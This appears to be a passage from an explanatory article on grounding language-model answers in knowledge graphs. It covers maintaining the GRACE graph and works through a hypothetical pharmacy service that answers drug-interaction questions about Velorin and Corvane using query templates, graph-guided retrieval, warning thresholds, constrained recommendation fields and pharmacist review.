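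The human reviewers left one of the 29 claims unresolved, while the automated reviewer left 13. The study had no answer key for these claims, so it cannot show whether the human or automated reviews were more accurate.

Yi and colleagues identify graph construction as the main burden and note that GRACE treats every source document as equally reliable, although sources go out of date and newer ones replace them. Maintaining an expert graph therefore includes removing old claims as well as adding new ones. If a curator withdraws a document, the software should find the triples that depend on it and rebuild any trie that contains them.

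### Two questions about Velorin

Suppose a pharmacy wants a service that can answer two questions:

- Which interactions with Velorin does the graph record?
- I take Velorin for gout and my doctor has prescribed Corvane. Can I take both?

The first question asks about the contents of the graph, so the answer is a list of recorded drugs. The pharmacy should use a fixed query and a template. A language model could help to interpret the question, but it has no reason to write the answer. The software should ask the user to confirm the drug if the spelling does not match exactly, then return a reply such as this:

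"The graph records interactions between Velorin and two drugs: Tasmide and Brenil. Other interactions may exist."

The pharmacy can test this part of the service by comparing each reply with the result of the query.

The same query would answer the second question poorly, because a patient could take Corvane's absence from the list to mean that the drugs are safe together. The paths from both drugs to class K are relevant, but they do not show whether the drugs interact.

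Graph-guided retrieval is a better starting point here. Software can put those paths in the prompt, along with the official leaflets for the two drugs. The model can then explain that Corvane belongs to the same class as a drug with a recorded interaction, and that the graph neither confirms nor rules out an interaction with Corvane itself.

Suppose pharmacists estimate from past cases that a drug in Corvane's position has a 30% chance of interacting with Velorin. If missing an interaction is nine times as bad as a needless warning, the service should warn the patient whenever the chance is above 10%, so it should give a warning here. The estimate has to come from evidence about drugs, not from the probability that the model assigns to the word "Corvane".

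The pharmacy can still restrict the most important part of the reply, the recommended action, to a short list that its pharmacists have approved, such as "Speak to a pharmacist before taking these together" and "Get urgent medical help". The list should not include "These drugs are safe together", because a missing triple cannot support that claim. A mask on this field would prevent the model from generating any other recommendation there.

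The explanation would remain unrestricted, so it could contain a false statement or an invented dose. A pharmacist should check it before the patient acts on it. If no pharmacist is available, the service should leave out the explanation and show only the recorded facts, the warning and the instruction to speak to a pharmacist.
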